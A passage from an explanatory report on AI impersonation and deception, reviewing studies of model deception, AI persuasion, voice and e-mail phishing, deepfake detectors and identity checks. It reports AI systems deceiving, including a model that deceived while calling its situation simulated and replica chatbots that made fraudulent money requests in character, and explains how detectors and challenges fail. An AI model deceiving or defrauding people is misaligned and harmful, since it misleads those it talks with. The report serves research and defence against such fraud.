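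So a belief that the people were fictional does not seem to explain the behaviour fully. However, a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what guides it in the middle of a task, especially if its beliefs shift as it reasons. A supporter of the role-play account could also say that the model was playing a character who attacks regardless. That would fit the results, but it would fit almost any other results too, so it does not help predict when a system will deceive.

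Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In a separate post, AISI (2026) discusses the incident as an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits it was given. This description applies whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

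### From stories about burglars to real quizzes

Hagendorff (2024), in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, tested whether models could work out which statement would create a false belief. Each test was a short story ending in a choice, such as where to send a burglar looking for a valuable object. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 99.16% of the simple stories. In harder ones, the other character expected a trick, so the model had to reason about what that character believed about its intentions. GPT-4 succeeded in 71.46% of these when it reasoned step by step. Earlier language models largely lacked the ability.

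The burglars in the experiment were fictional, and most people would mislead a burglar. The experiment was good evidence that a model could reason about a false belief, but weak evidence about whether it could mislead a real person who was free to reply.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants answered quiz questions while a persuader argued for either a right or a wrong answer. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet won people over more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, whichever kind of answer it argued for, and it did so without imitating anyone the participants knew. When it argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy and earnings fell.

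Together with the replica experiments, these results are some evidence that imitation and deception are different skills. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the simple stories, but its successor GPT-4o was the least convincing replica in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The best replica there used a far smaller model, fine-tuned on the target's messages. Its advantage came from data about one person, and a model that small would not be expected to reason especially well about other minds.

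This comparison has two weaknesses. Researchers have not given both kinds of test to the same set of systems, and GPT-4o may have fully understood what the judges expected but been unable to drop its polished style. If so, it had the skill that imitation and deception share, and lacked only the ability to change its style.

### Requests for money in character

Shi and colleagues also tested whether their models would commit fraud while impersonating the target. Every model they tested, including those with explicit safety measures, eventually made fraudulent requests for money in character, some based on invented emergencies.

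The replicas differed greatly in how well they imitated, but all of them made such requests. A poor imitator can therefore be as willing to take part in a deception as a good one. Shi and colleagues suggest that safety research has focused on directly harmful behaviour and paid less attention to what models do when playing characters.

They describe one of these models as engaging in the deception "unknowingly". Whoever set up the replica would be the deceiver under the definition that requires intention, though the replica itself could qualify under a behavioural definition. The experiment did not measure how often a friend or parent would have paid, so it does not show whether the replicas were good at fraud. Newer models may also behave differently.

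### Does a scam call need to sound human?

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing likeness with persuasion. The researchers surveyed 4,100 American adults and interviewed another 12 people in depth. Each survey participant received a recording or transcript of one scam call, in which the caller was either a person or one of six AI voice systems. The scams included a credit card problem, an appeal for donations and a sister in distress. Participants rated the caller and said whether they would comply.

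Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest figure, 36.1%, was for a cloned voice playing the sister. The reported odds of compliance for this call were 5.33 times those for the credit card scam, which implies a rate of about 10% for that scam. The figure for a human voice asking for donations was 32.6%, so an unrelated caller with a good story could get almost as much agreement as the sister.

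The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other quality participants rated, including how human the voice sounded. This held whether listeners thought they were hearing a person or an AI. The result fits the view that likeness and persuasion are separate, though the evidence is weaker than it appears.

For one thing, the same people rated both how persuasive a caller was and how willing they would be to comply. Calling a caller persuasive comes close to saying "this would work on me", so the two ratings were bound to agree to some extent. Ratings of trustworthiness, persuasiveness and human-likeness also rose and fell together, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any one of them. And most of the voices sounded very human, so human-likeness varied too little to predict much.

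Sounding human is also different from sounding like the target. All participants heard the same prepared recordings, so they had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's. The study therefore could not show how much difference a copy of her real voice would have made. The sister's call also differed from the credit card call in its story as well as its voice.

Listeners were poor at telling AI callers from human ones and tended to judge both to be AI. They correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. They were therefore only about 0.9 to 1.3 times as likely to judge an AI voice to be AI as they were to judge a human voice to be AI. Frequent users of AI did no better than people who never used it.

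Compliance and deception are also different measurements. Some participants may have been willing to comply with a caller they believed was a machine, since charities and banks use automated calls. A person who donates to a caller they know is synthetic has no false belief about the voice, though they may have a false belief about the charity.

The main limitation is that the 36.1% comes from a questionnaire. TechRadar points out that it measures self-reported willingness, not the share of people who handed over money. The figure could be too high, because "unsure" counted as possible compliance and agreeing had no consequences. It could also be too low, because people filling in a survey about suspicious calls have time to think, while a real caller with a crying voice and a deadline gives them very little.

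#### Clicks instead of intentions

In a smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) e-mailed 101 participants and recorded whether they clicked on a link.

| E-mail | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The automated system first built a profile of each recipient, and 88% of these profiles were accurate. The profiles described the person to be persuaded, whereas a replica's records mainly describe the person it imitates. In the single-skill argument, knowledge of the recipient corresponds to knowledge of the judge, and it can be useful even when no one is being imitated.

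With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be luck, but the true difference between AI and experts could be 20 points or more despite their near tie. The whole message also varied between groups, so it is unclear from the clicks whether people responded to the supposed sender, the subject or the wording. Clicking a link also takes much less trust than sending money.

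Heiding and colleagues conclude in the voice study that the main danger at present is cheap automation, not unusually persuasive machines. They estimate that human callers at American wages would lose money on such scams, while several AI systems could roughly break even or make a small profit. A fraudster can therefore do more harm by making more calls with a system that is no better than a human at imitation or deception.

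### Varying likeness and persuasiveness separately

To separate the two skills, researchers would have to vary likeness and persuasiveness independently and measure what people do. Friends of a target could agree in advance that they might receive a test message sometime in the following months. The message would contain a harmless request, such as moving an appointment, and the researchers would explain the test immediately afterwards.

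Each friend would be randomly assigned to hear from a close or a rough replica, and to receive a strong or a weak reason for the request. Other friends and strangers would rate these versions beforehand, so that the people whose compliance was measured would not also judge how persuasive the messages were. Afterwards, each friend would say who they had thought was writing, which is needed to distinguish people who were deceived from people who would have moved the appointment for anyone.

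The four groups would correspond to the four rows of the invented table. If likeness works only by making the sender's identity credible, it should make no difference among friends who doubted the sender all along. This comparison needs some care because the friends who doubt a rough replica will not be the same people as those who doubt a close one.

The design would show how likeness and persuasion combine in one message, but testing whether they are one skill also requires many different systems. Each system would imitate a target in one task. In another, it would argue for a false quiz answer without posing as anyone. If the best imitators were also the best at misleading people in the quiz, even after allowing for general ability, that would be good evidence for a single skill. If fine-tuning on a target's messages improved the imitation but left the quiz results unchanged, the skills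 could be trained separately.

Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people, split into four groups of 400, to detect a ten-percentage-point difference between the effect of likeness on strong requests and its effect on weak ones. This assumes that around 15% of people would comply on average.

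## Can software tell a replica from the person?

Software that checks a call, video or message usually estimates either whether a machine generated it (synthetic-media detection) or whether it matches a particular person (verification). The result of one check does not establish the result of the other.

| Who is on the phone | Synthetic speech? | The target? |
|---|---|---|
| The target, speaking normally | No | Yes |
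| The target, typing words for a clone of her own voice | Yes | Yes |
| A human mimic | No | No |
| A fraudster with a voice clone | Yes | No |

Some people speak through clones of their own voices. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) writes that the term "voice cloning" probably comes from work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Companies now make such voices for people who are about to lose their own.

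Human mimics can also be very good. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fake video of Barack Obama in which AI altered the picture but the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice. If a bank blocked all synthetic speech, it would shut out a customer who needs a clone of her own voice to speak, but it wouldn't stop a human mimic. If it instead checked only whether the voice matched the customer's, it might let in a fraudster.

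### Learning the traces of generation

A speech detector first turns a recording into features, numbers that describe the sound. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which features go with synthetic speech. Engineers designed some of these features by hand for natural speech, and others come from large networks trained on genuine recordings.

King explains that current detectors mostly rely on small flaws in the sound wave, which listeners may not hear. One example is digital silence, a stretch with no signal, which a microphone in a real room never records. Another comes from neural audio codecs, programs that compress and rebuild sound, which many speech generators use as their last stage. In one experiment, researchers passed natural recordings through such codecs and trained a detector on the results. The detector then recognised speech from a generator that was not in its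 training data, because that generator also used a codec. If phone services adopt these codecs, which King considers possible, the same detector could flag a genuine caller.

Detectors can also pick up accidental patterns in their training examples. In two editions of ASVspoof, a series of contests in detecting synthetic speech, the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones, so a detector could score well by measuring the silence.

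This reliance on specific traces makes speech from new generators hard to detect. In the first ASVspoof contest, in 2015, detectors were almost perfect on generators in their training data but very poor on one that wasn't. King describes later work in which some detectors failed even on familiar generators when the generators' settings changed slightly. Some researchers therefore train detectors to draw a tight boundary around genuine speech and treat anything outside it as suspicious. This approach should depend less on knowing every generator, but the detector still has to allow for genuine speakers who sound unusual.

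Some video detectors examine single frames for odd textures or patterns left by the generator, while others compare frames over time for flicker or a face that gradually changes. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, add biological signs such as blinking and the faint changes in skin colour that follow a heartbeat. They point out that newer generators can imitate many of these signs, and that any remaining traces can be lost before the video reaches the viewer.

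Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice is missing, but a detector may need it. Studies cited in *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that image detectors handled ordinary recompression and resizing poorly. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Telephone calls lose even more detail, because a traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes any trace of faking outside that range.

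According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), researchers have mostly tested detectors on neutral, read speech, and most detectors take a complete audio file as input. In a fraudulent family-emergency call, the supposed relative may be sobbing, and the software would have to classify the voice before the call ends.

### Fakes collected in 2024

Chandra and colleagues measured how differently detection software performs in laboratory tests and in real use. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024, on social media or on a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

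The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Material | Three open-source detectors, original test data | The same detectors, 2024 material | After further training on part of the 2024 material | Best commercial detector, 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
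| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, based on how often their own labellers agreed.

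People often submitted items because they could not judge them, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than people would see on an ordinary day on social media, which would lower detectors' scores. The audio labels, however, favour commercial detectors. When the labellers could not trace a recording to its source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

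Out-of-date training explains much of the fall, since more training on the 2024 material restored most of the lost performance for audio. Poor tuning also played a part. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one of the simple image detectors more carefully, which raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%, nearly level with the best commercial product.

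### Newer generators

Video detectors trained on old examples now do even worse on new fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of a single person speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a recent set of face swaps and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

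Some detectors did much worse than guessing on particular generators. One had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually scored the synthetic clips as more genuine than the real ones.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector three times, each time on clips from one of the new generators. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with one generator's clips, hardly changed with another's, and fell to 0.72 with a third's. New examples can help, but it is hard to predict which ones will improve detection of clips from other generators.

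These clips are newer than Chandra and colleagues' material but less like what people see online, because the researchers made them under controlled conditions and removed the sound. Without sound, detectors could not check whether the lips matched the words. Some clips started from the first frame of a real video, including footage of public figures, so they showed a recognisable person. But the detectors judged only whether a clip was synthetic, not whether it really showed that person.

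More varied training data has improved the detection of fake speech. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on nine commercial voice services. After training on a more varied and carefully weighted set of examples, it recognised 92% of the clips from one service, up from 76%.

The most favourable results come from a leaderboard run by Podonos, a company that scores detectors against labels it keeps private. Its test has 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half from about 25 speech generators. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report the standings of 29 October 2026, from which these are examples:

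| Detector | Accuracy | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender (on the clips it accepted) | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open-source) | 70.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AASIST (open-source) | 48.2% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

Two commercial detectors, Hive and Reality Defender, made different kinds of mistakes. Hive missed almost a third of the synthetic clips, while Reality Defender flagged more than half of the genuine ones as fake. Most of the open-source detectors did little better than guessing, and one scored 50% by labelling every clip as fake.

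The authors work for the company that ranks first. Podonos scored the company's predictions, but under the current rules, vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so weak results may stay hidden. The genuine clips are also easier than they could be, because they come from three well-known public collections of people reading aloud, which some detectors may have been trained on. Podonos has prepared versions of the test that simulate phone lines, but had published no results for them by the end of October.

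A detector that scores well on one set of genuine recordings may do poorly on another. The detector described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) achieved perfect scores in three of a contest's four categories, but in the fourth it flagged 11.25% of previously unseen genuine recordings as fake. Its developers suspect one of their own rules, which treated files with an unexpected sampling rate as fake. That would mean the detector rejected these recordings because of how the files had been saved.

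### What counts as an alarm

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the software flags a recording as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* describes a test in which journalists sent 84 short clips, about half of them clones of NPR reporters, to three companies. One of them, AI Voice Detector, got 20 wrong when any score of 60% or more counted as AI. The company later relabelled scores between 20% and 80% as inconclusive, which left five clips wrong and 32 without a verdict.

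Another company, AI or Not, released an updated model after NPR told it which service had made the clones. The new model caught most of the clones but also flagged more real voices as fake. The trial was small and informal, and the products have changed since.

### Comparing voices against a threshold

Speaker verification is meant to establish who is speaking, whatever produced the sound. The customer first provides a recording, which the system turns into a speaker embedding, the same kind of numerical description of a voice that cloning systems use. When someone later calls under that name, the system makes an embedding of the new speech and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough:

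**accept if cos(stored embedding, caller's embedding) ≥ threshold**

The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Caller | Similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.88 | Accepts | Accepts |
| The target with a heavy cold | 0.76 | Accepts | Rejects |
| A stranger | 0.25 | Rejects | Rejects |
| A clone of the target's voice | 0.84 | Accepts | Rejects |

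Both thresholds reject a stranger, but only the stricter one rejects the clone, and it also rejects the target when they have a cold. A better clone might score as high as the target does at their best, and then no threshold would separate the two.

Cloning is a particular problem for this method because a clone is built to match the target's embedding. Developers use speaker verification to check whether their synthetic speech has the intended voice. According to King, early synthetic speech fooled verification systems, even though it sounded poor to listeners, because the generators and the verification systems used similar statistical models.

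Speaker verification can still help against a human mimic, whom a detector of synthetic speech should correctly classify as human. King writes that verification systems have long been better than human listeners at telling speakers apart.

Banks and other operators can combine the two checks and accept only callers who match the stored voice and do not sound synthetic. The detector can then catch clones that pass the voice match, but it is still weak against new generators and on poor lines. The combined system also rejects a customer who speaks through a clone of her own voice, unless the operator gives her another way to prove who she is.

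### Habits of movement and speech

A replica can have the right face and voice but the wrong mannerisms. One person may tilt her head whenever she stresses a word, and another may press his lips together before disagreeing. Software can track these movements across many hours of video of a person and record which ones tend to occur together. It can then check whether a new video fits that profile, much as speaker verification checks a voice.

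Such a model is most promising against a live face swap, which may look like the target but has the performer's movements. A video made by changing only the lips in old footage is harder to catch, because most of the movements are the target's own. This limitation could matter in practice, since police said the fraudsters in the Arup call had apparently prepared video from existing footage.

The model also needs a lot of genuine material from similar situations, because people move differently at a lectern than at a kitchen table. Sarah Barrington, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone listening tests, told NPR that specific algorithms could detect fakes of world leaders whose voices are well documented, but that this would not work for less well-known people. A company could in principle record its senior staff for this purpose, but a grandmother is unlikely to have hours of labelled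 video of her grandson.

### Comparing writing styles

Authorship verification is the text counterpart of speaker verification. One common method turns each text into a style embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts by the same author. But people often write about the same subjects, so a poorly designed system may match texts by subject instead of style.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes how the developers of one such system dealt with this. They trained it on sets of three Reddit posts. Each set had two posts by one author from different conversations, and a third post by someone else from one of those conversations. Training moved the embeddings of the first author's two posts closer together than those of the two posts from the same conversation.

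Abbas tested this system on 600 passages of 500 words. Each passage had two continuations of about the same length, one by the original author and one by a language model instructed to continue in the same style. The system chose the continuation whose style embedding was more similar to the passage's. Abbas also gave GPT-4o the same choice. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the system and GPT-4o each picked the human continuation when GPT-4o had written the other one.

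| Kind of text | Style embeddings | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| Television and film scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% |
| All | 81.5% | 67.7% |

When a Llama model had written the alternative, the style embeddings were right 80.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 84.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o may therefore have particular trouble recognising its own writing. With podcast transcripts, it usually chose its own polished prose over the real speaker's rambling.

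This experiment mixes identifying who wrote a text with detecting whether a machine wrote it, because the wrong answer was always machine-written. A system that detected only that real podcast speech is untidy would have picked the human continuation without using any information about the speaker. The test also let the systems compare two candidates, whereas someone who receives a single message can compare it only with the sender's earlier writing.

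Language models can also copy the writing habits that the software measures. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, models given a few samples fooled such software with nearly all their imitation e-mails.

#### Short messages

A chat message gives the software far less to work with than 500 words. Suppose, as an illustration, that the target writes "haha" in 10% of messages and an imitator does so in 5%. A message with "haha" is twice as likely to come from the target, but a message without it is only 0.95 times as likely, and most messages will be without it. If the target really is writing and each message is independent, the evidence grows on average by

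**0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.021**

per message on a logarithmic scale. A likelihood ratio of 20 in the target's favour corresponds to about 3.0 on that scale, so it would take around 145 messages.

Real software needs fewer messages because it combines many writing habits. But habits often occur together, so they don't all count as separate evidence. A replica fine-tuned on the target's messages may also say "haha" about as often as she does. The target's own e-mails can stop matching her profile if she asks a chatbot to tidy them up. Software might then correctly report that the wording is not typical of her, even though she read and approved every sentence.

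### A million calls

Even a detector with few errors raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. For example, a phone company might screen a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. If its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it will flag 95 clones and 9,999 genuine calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
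| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. The judge's formula gives the same result. An alarm is strong evidence of cloning, since it is 95 times as likely for a cloned call as for a genuine one (0.95 / 0.01). But the odds that a call is cloned are only 100 to 999,900 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 95 raises them to just 95 to 9,999.

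*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) made the same point about video. It suggested that fewer than one in a million videos might be fake, in which case even an extremely accurate detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Ho and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state how common attacks are in the intended setting and what share of alarms would be correct there.

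The share can change enormously with the setting. All the following figures are illustrations, and the detector catches 95% of clones in every row.

| Setting | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million calls, 100 cloned | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same calls, better detector | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
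| 10,000 calls that request a new payment, 100 cloned | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 200 disputed recordings, 100 cloned | 1% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

In this table, choosing which calls to check improves the result more than cutting the detector's false alarm rate to a tenth. The first and third rows use the same detector, but in the third row the bank doesn't check calls in which a cloned voice could do little harm.

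### Where an alarm is useful

A bank that froze an account after every alarm in the first row would anger about 9,999 genuine customers to stop 95 frauds. If an alarm only leads to a second check, such as calling the customer back on a known number, false alarms do much less harm. At three minutes each, 10,094 calls would take about 505 hours of staff time, compared with 50,000 hours for checking everybody. With the narrower selection in the third row, 194 calls would take less than ten hours.

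Ho and colleagues note that an extra check may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another. A finance department can tolerate a short delay before a large transfer, but emergency operators cannot ask a caller to wait while they ring back. The detector also raised no alarm for five clones, and staff who treat the absence of an alarm as proof of identity may become less careful with such calls.

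Ho and colleagues propose counting an attack as prevented only if the victim has not done what the attacker wanted. By that measure, a correct alarm does not prevent an attack if it comes after the transfer or if the victim ignores it. They describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer asked to meet in person, so the employer did not have to rely on a detector.

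Investigators working after the event have better conditions because they can look for the original footage, obtain a less compressed copy and question the people involved. They also start with recordings that someone already has reason to doubt, so their situation is closer to the last row of the table. Some software also estimates which generator produced a recording, or whether two converted voices came from the same performer. A company may also recognise output from its own service. NPR reports that ElevenLabs, whose technology produced the fake Biden calls, offers a tool that detects speech from its own generator.

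Investigators can use several detectors to support a conclusion, but they should not multiply the results together, because two detectors trained on the same collection of fakes may both react to the same harmless oddity in a recording. Chandra and colleagues never labeled a recording based on detectors alone. They first searched for its source and listened for other signs that it was fake.

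## How can identity be checked without judging the likeness?

Recognizing a voice or face is weak evidence of identity when it can be copied. In the listening tests, people were only about 1.2 times as likely to hear a match when the voice came from the real speaker as when it came from a clone. A better check requires something that even a perfect likeness would not provide, such as control of a phone number the judge already has, a secret, or a cryptographic key (a long random number stored on a device).

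In the judge's formula, the value of passing a check is

**likelihood ratio = P(the target passes) / P(an impostor passes)**

Better cloning makes an impostor more likely to pass any test of voice or face, but it doesn't help them pass a test that involves calling the target back on the target's own phone. Suppose the target answers a return call 90% of the time and an impostor has taken over the target's phone in 1% of cases. The real person is then 90 times as likely to pass as an impostor, however good the clone.

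Some services treat a customer's voice as a kind of password, though the customer can't change it if someone copies it. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports tests of commercial speaker verification using cloned voices of Mandarin speakers. In those tests, verification was only a partial defence against clones made from a few minutes of speech.

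| Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The person who answers controls the target's phone |
| Code word | The other person knows the word |
| Question about shared experience | The other person knows the answer or guessed it |
| Live challenge | The voice or picture held up during an unexpected task |
| Signed message | Someone with the target's key signed exactly this message |
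| Provenance record | A particular signer vouched for the file's history, and the file has not changed since |
| Personhood credential | An issuer believes the holder is a real person |

### Calling back

The judge can end the conversation and call the target back on a number from the judge's own records. A number in the suspicious message is useless because the impostor chose it. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification because it uses a different channel from the request.

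In the Arup fraud, the employee doubted a message and tried to check it by joining a video call that the fraudsters had arranged. A call to the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have reached the real officer.

The method fails if the impostor has taken over the target's phone number or account. The people who posed as senior US officials sent links that could give them access to recipients' accounts, and anyone who then wrote to one of those accounts to check a message would have reached the impostor. Checking a written message by phone is therefore safer than replying to it. The target may also not answer, and callers in family-emergency frauds can explain this in advance by saying that the relative's phone is broken.

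In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) write that calling back and asking personal questions can often stop scams that copy a relative's voice. They did not test this, and crime reports are a poor guide to how often it works because many failed attempts go unreported. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends that companies combine detection software with out-of-band verification, which means confirming identity through a separate channel.

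### The Ferrari call

In July 2024, someone posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, contacted another executive at the carmaker on WhatsApp. The account had Vigna's name and profile but not his usual number, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Ferrari Exec Suspects Call From CEO Is Deepfaked*. The impostor then phoned, speaking with Vigna's southern Italian accent, and pressed the executive to help with a confidential and urgent transaction.

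The executive said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call then ended abruptly, Fortune (2024) reports. The account comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The question worked because the answer was recent, known to very few people and hard to guess. But the executive was already suspicious when he asked it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* mentions slight inconsistencies in the caller's tone. With a better clone, he might not have asked. If people believe by default, as Levine argues, requiring a second check on every request for a new payment protects a company better than relying on employees to become suspicious.

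The same question could fail against a replica that holds the target's messages. A retrieval system could find the title if Vigna had recommended the book in writing, but not if he had only recommended it aloud over lunch. Answering a direct question is probably easier for such a system than choosing what to mention unprompted, because the question provides something to search for.

Judges can also give the answer away, as Nadia did with the sailing weekend in the earlier example. Asking "Where did we go that weekend?" would have required the other party to know the answer. A question about something that never happened might work even against a replica with a full archive. The target would probably object, whereas a replica trained to please people might go along with it. The replica experiments did not test this.

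### Comparing secrets by number

A code word is a secret that people agree on in advance to confirm each other's identity. The FBI advised families in December 2024 to choose one. It is best to agree on the word in person, because an impersonator with access to the message archive could find a word sent by message.

The following figures are an illustration. They assume that every answer is equally likely and that the impostor has done no research.

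| Secret | Possible answers | Chance of guessing right | Expected right guesses in 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with ten plausible answers | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Four random digits | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Two words drawn at random from a list of 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 0.00002% | 0.0002 |

The two words give 2,048 × 2,048 combinations, or about 4.2 million. The last column matters because automated calls are cheap. A fraudster who reaches a thousand families would guess correctly about a hundred times on a question with ten possible answers, but would almost certainly never guess the two words. The calculation holds only for words drawn at random, because a fraudster could learn a word such as the dog's name from the family's holiday photos.

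Guessing is only one way to get the right answer. If *k* is the chance that the impostor already knows the secret, and *N* is the number of possible answers, then

**P(impostor answers correctly) = k + (1 − k) / N**

Suppose the target answers correctly 95% of the time. If an impostor has a 50% chance of having found the answer to the ten-answer question in old messages, and otherwise guesses, the impostor succeeds 55% of the time, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If the code word has a 1% chance of having leaked, the ratio is about 95. A third random word would hardly raise the ratio, because almost all the remaining risk comes from a leak.

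A code word can leak when someone overhears it, writes it down or gives it to an impostor during an earlier call. Once the family has used a code word on an unsafe line, they need a new one. People also forget code words, especially if they have never had to use them. In the illustration, the real person fails 5% of the time, so a wrong answer is a good reason to call back but not proof of fraud.

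Advice to use code words is common, but there is little evidence of how often a frightened parent remembers to ask for one.

### Challenges during a call

A live challenge is a request for the caller to do something unexpected, such as turning their head, covering their mouth or whispering. An impersonator playing a prepared recording cannot comply, but one converting their voice or face live can, though the unusual movement or sound may cause visible or audible errors in the conversion.

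Asking a person on camera to turn their head still depends on flaws in the likeness, so a perfect live copy would pass. Passing also doesn't establish who the person is, because a stranger showing his own face would pass too.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 108 live video sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swap programs to appear as someone else in the other 72. Each volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions in random order. An existing detector, not trained on either program, scored the video.

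The detector's AUC (1 would be perfect) was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and 0.988 averaged over the actions. Some of this improvement may come from having more video to judge, because the gains from individual kinds of action were smaller and less certain.

| Action | AUC, first program | AUC, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expressions | 0.871 | 0.924 |
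| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The second program was harder to detect when the person covered their face than when they held still. This may be because the program had a feature that kept hands and other objects visible in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues did not test it with the feature turned off. A challenge that exposed older software can therefore be useless against newer software, or even make it harder to detect.

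Genuine volunteers also responded faster. They typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an action that the system accepted, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two programs. The extra time includes the delay from generating and transmitting the swapped face. A session's average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, so it is much weaker evidence than the picture. A genuine caller with a slow connection or a stiff neck might also take longer.

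The full system, which combined several signals, let through 2.8% of the face swaps (2 of 72) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (4 of 36). These figures exclude sessions in which someone ran out of time. A bank that turned away one in nine genuine customers would need another way to identify them.

#### Challenges for voices

*PITCH* is a similar system for phone calls. Mittal and colleagues recorded 100 people performing 20 vocal tasks and made 1.6 million cloned versions. On ordinary speech, their detector's AUC was 0.560, little better than guessing. With the ten most useful tasks, it rose to 0.887. The most effective tasks included whispering, speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth and playing sound in the background.

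On a harder set of clips, listeners were right 72.6% of the time. Showing them the software's prediction raised this to 79.4%, and letting the software decide when they were unsure raised it to 84.5%. The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, so involving listeners gave them more control but made the decisions slightly less accurate. When the software was wrong, its prediction misled listeners in 29.8% of cases.

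Voice challenges also go out of date. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) described an earlier system that combined such tasks with separate checks of the caller's identity and of whether the caller had performed the task. Without those checks, an impostor could ignore the task or switch off the clone to do it. A year later, Mittal and colleagues found that six of the system's nine tasks no longer worked against a newer voice converter.

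*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* suggests asking callers to repeat random phrases. This stops a caller who is playing a recording, but a person speaking through a live voice converter can repeat any phrase. For this reason, Mittal and colleagues argue that checks for a live speaker are, in principle, ineffective against live conversion.

### Signed messages and provenance records

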